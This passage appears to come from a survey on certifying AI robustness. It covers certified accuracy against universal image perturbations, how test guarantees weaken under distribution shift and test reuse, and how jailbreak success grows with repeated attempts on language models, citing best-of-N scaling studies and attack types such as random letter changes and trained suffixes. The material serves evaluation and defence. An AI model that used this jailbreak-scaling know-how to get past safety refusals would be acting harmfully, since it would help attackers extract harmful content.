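Zeng and colleagues extend the result from the sample to the whole source, using the argument about the best attack. With 1,000 images, they conclude with 90% confidence that the four-layer MNIST network keeps more than 84.7% accuracy under any universal perturbation of up to 6. The allowance for an unlucky sample is only about 3.5 points, compared with about 11 if they had used 100 images.

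Xu and Singh (2024) introduced a training method that makes networks easier to certify against universal attacks. For each image in a batch of five, the method finds a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it and adds that perturbation to the other four. It then uses interval bounds to train the network to be correct on the four perturbed images and everything in a small region around each. Xu and Singh compared this with three methods that train against per-input perturbations. The table gives the best result among those three in each column. Certified accuracy means accuracy guaranteed under universal perturbations.

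| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy, best per-input method | Ordinary accuracy, universal method | Certified accuracy, best per-input method | Certified accuracy, universal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 of the full range | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 of the full range | 98.8% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.8% | 83.5% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
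| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.8% | 63.1% | 41.6% | 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 29.0% | 35.6% | 24.7% | 26.3% |

The main benefit is higher ordinary accuracy. The gain was largest on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8, though certified accuracy fell by 1.7 points there. When Xu and Singh also trained each image against its own perturbation, ordinary accuracy dropped to 50.2% and certified accuracy barely changed, at 40.1%. The gain therefore came from not defending each image against an attack designed for it alone. Xu and Singh warn that a network trained this way could give users a false sense of security if attackers can compute per-input attacks.

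Adversarial training against universal perturbations gave much higher ordinary accuracy (94.9%) but only 1.5% certified accuracy. Such a network may be robust in practice, but the certificate can't show it.

Xu and Singh certified images in groups of five because a joint calculation for the whole test set was infeasible. This allows the attacker a different perturbation for every group, so the guarantee still holds against a single universal perturbation, but it understates the network's robustness. Even with groups this small, certifying one network on the CIFAR-10 test set took about 11 hours.

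Newer methods have improved precision more than scale. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested theirs on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. They verified a related property, that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. Their method, which splits the problem according to the difference between two runs of the network, solved more cases than earlier approaches but can still raise false alarms. Zeng and colleagues describe networks for ImageNet as an open problem. All these methods also need a limit on the size of the perturbation, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not apply to a sticker that completely covers part of the image.

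### When the test stops matching the world

The sample sizes above are valid only if tasks after release come from the same source as the test. Suppose the tester has established an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but 10% of later tasks come from a domain absent from the test. The failure rate could then reach 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. The written attacks of Hofer and colleagues sometimes worked in other domains but had a 0% success rate in the travel domain, so a tester who used only travel tasks would have seen none of their successes.

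A change in the mix of familiar tasks weakens the guarantee less. If no kind of task becomes more than five times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold, from 1% to 5%. However, attackers can choose their tasks and will favour those on which their attacks succeed.

Attackers also design new attacks after release. A guarantee about one given attack does not cover these, but a limit on universal risk or robust error still holds for any new attack in the class, because it already covers the worst attack in that class. An updated model is a new candidate and needs its own test.

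Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on what the developer learns from each test. Suppose a developer submits up to 20 versions of a model, hears only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. Since every earlier answer was "fail", the developer could have chosen the whole sequence of versions in advance. The union bound over 20 versions then applies, and 300 tasks without a failure give a limit of 2% instead of 1%. But if the developer sees which tasks failed, those tasks become training data, just as held-out tasks do for an attacker, and the tester needs new ones.

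### Repeated attempts

An attack that fails once on a language model may work on a later attempt. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on every task on each attempt. A tester who tries it once on each task will measure a success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who tries it 1,000 times on each task will break more than 99.99% of them. If the attack instead always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the tester will measure the same 1%, but extra attempts won't break any more tasks. To predict the risk from a persistent attacker, the tester needs to know how the chance of success varies from task to task.

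Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from a small number of attempts per task. They assume that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of tasks that survive N attempts then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is a constant estimated from the data. A tester who has made n attempts per task can therefore predict

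success within N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n attempts) · (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of tasks fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% will fail within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000. Across the 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's measured success rate as exact. The simpler method does badly because it assumes that if 100 attempts at a request fail, all later attempts will fail too. With only 40 requests, the new method's average error rose to 2.9 points.

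This prediction is not a guarantee, and its errors tend to be in the dangerous direction. It was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the worst case, it was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

The experiments also show that a test with one attempt per task can rank attacks wrongly. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly changing letters and capitals worked less often than suffixes written by a specially trained model, but by 15 attempts it worked more often.

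The prediction depends on the assumed distribution. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of failing, so predicted attack success approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if the model would never comply with some requests. The prediction can also be too low. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that a strong attack on a weak model can make the surviving share shrink exponentially instead of as a power of N, because even the safest request keeps some minimum chance of failure on each attempt. If that minimum is 0.5%, for example, 900 further attempts leave at most about 1% of the surviving requests unbroken, whereas the power law with α = 0.3 would leave half of them.

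Halder and colleagues saw this change on Llama 3.2 3B, but the power law still fitted the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 under attack. Feng and colleagues add that the fitted values are specific to the attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of these has to estimate the values again.
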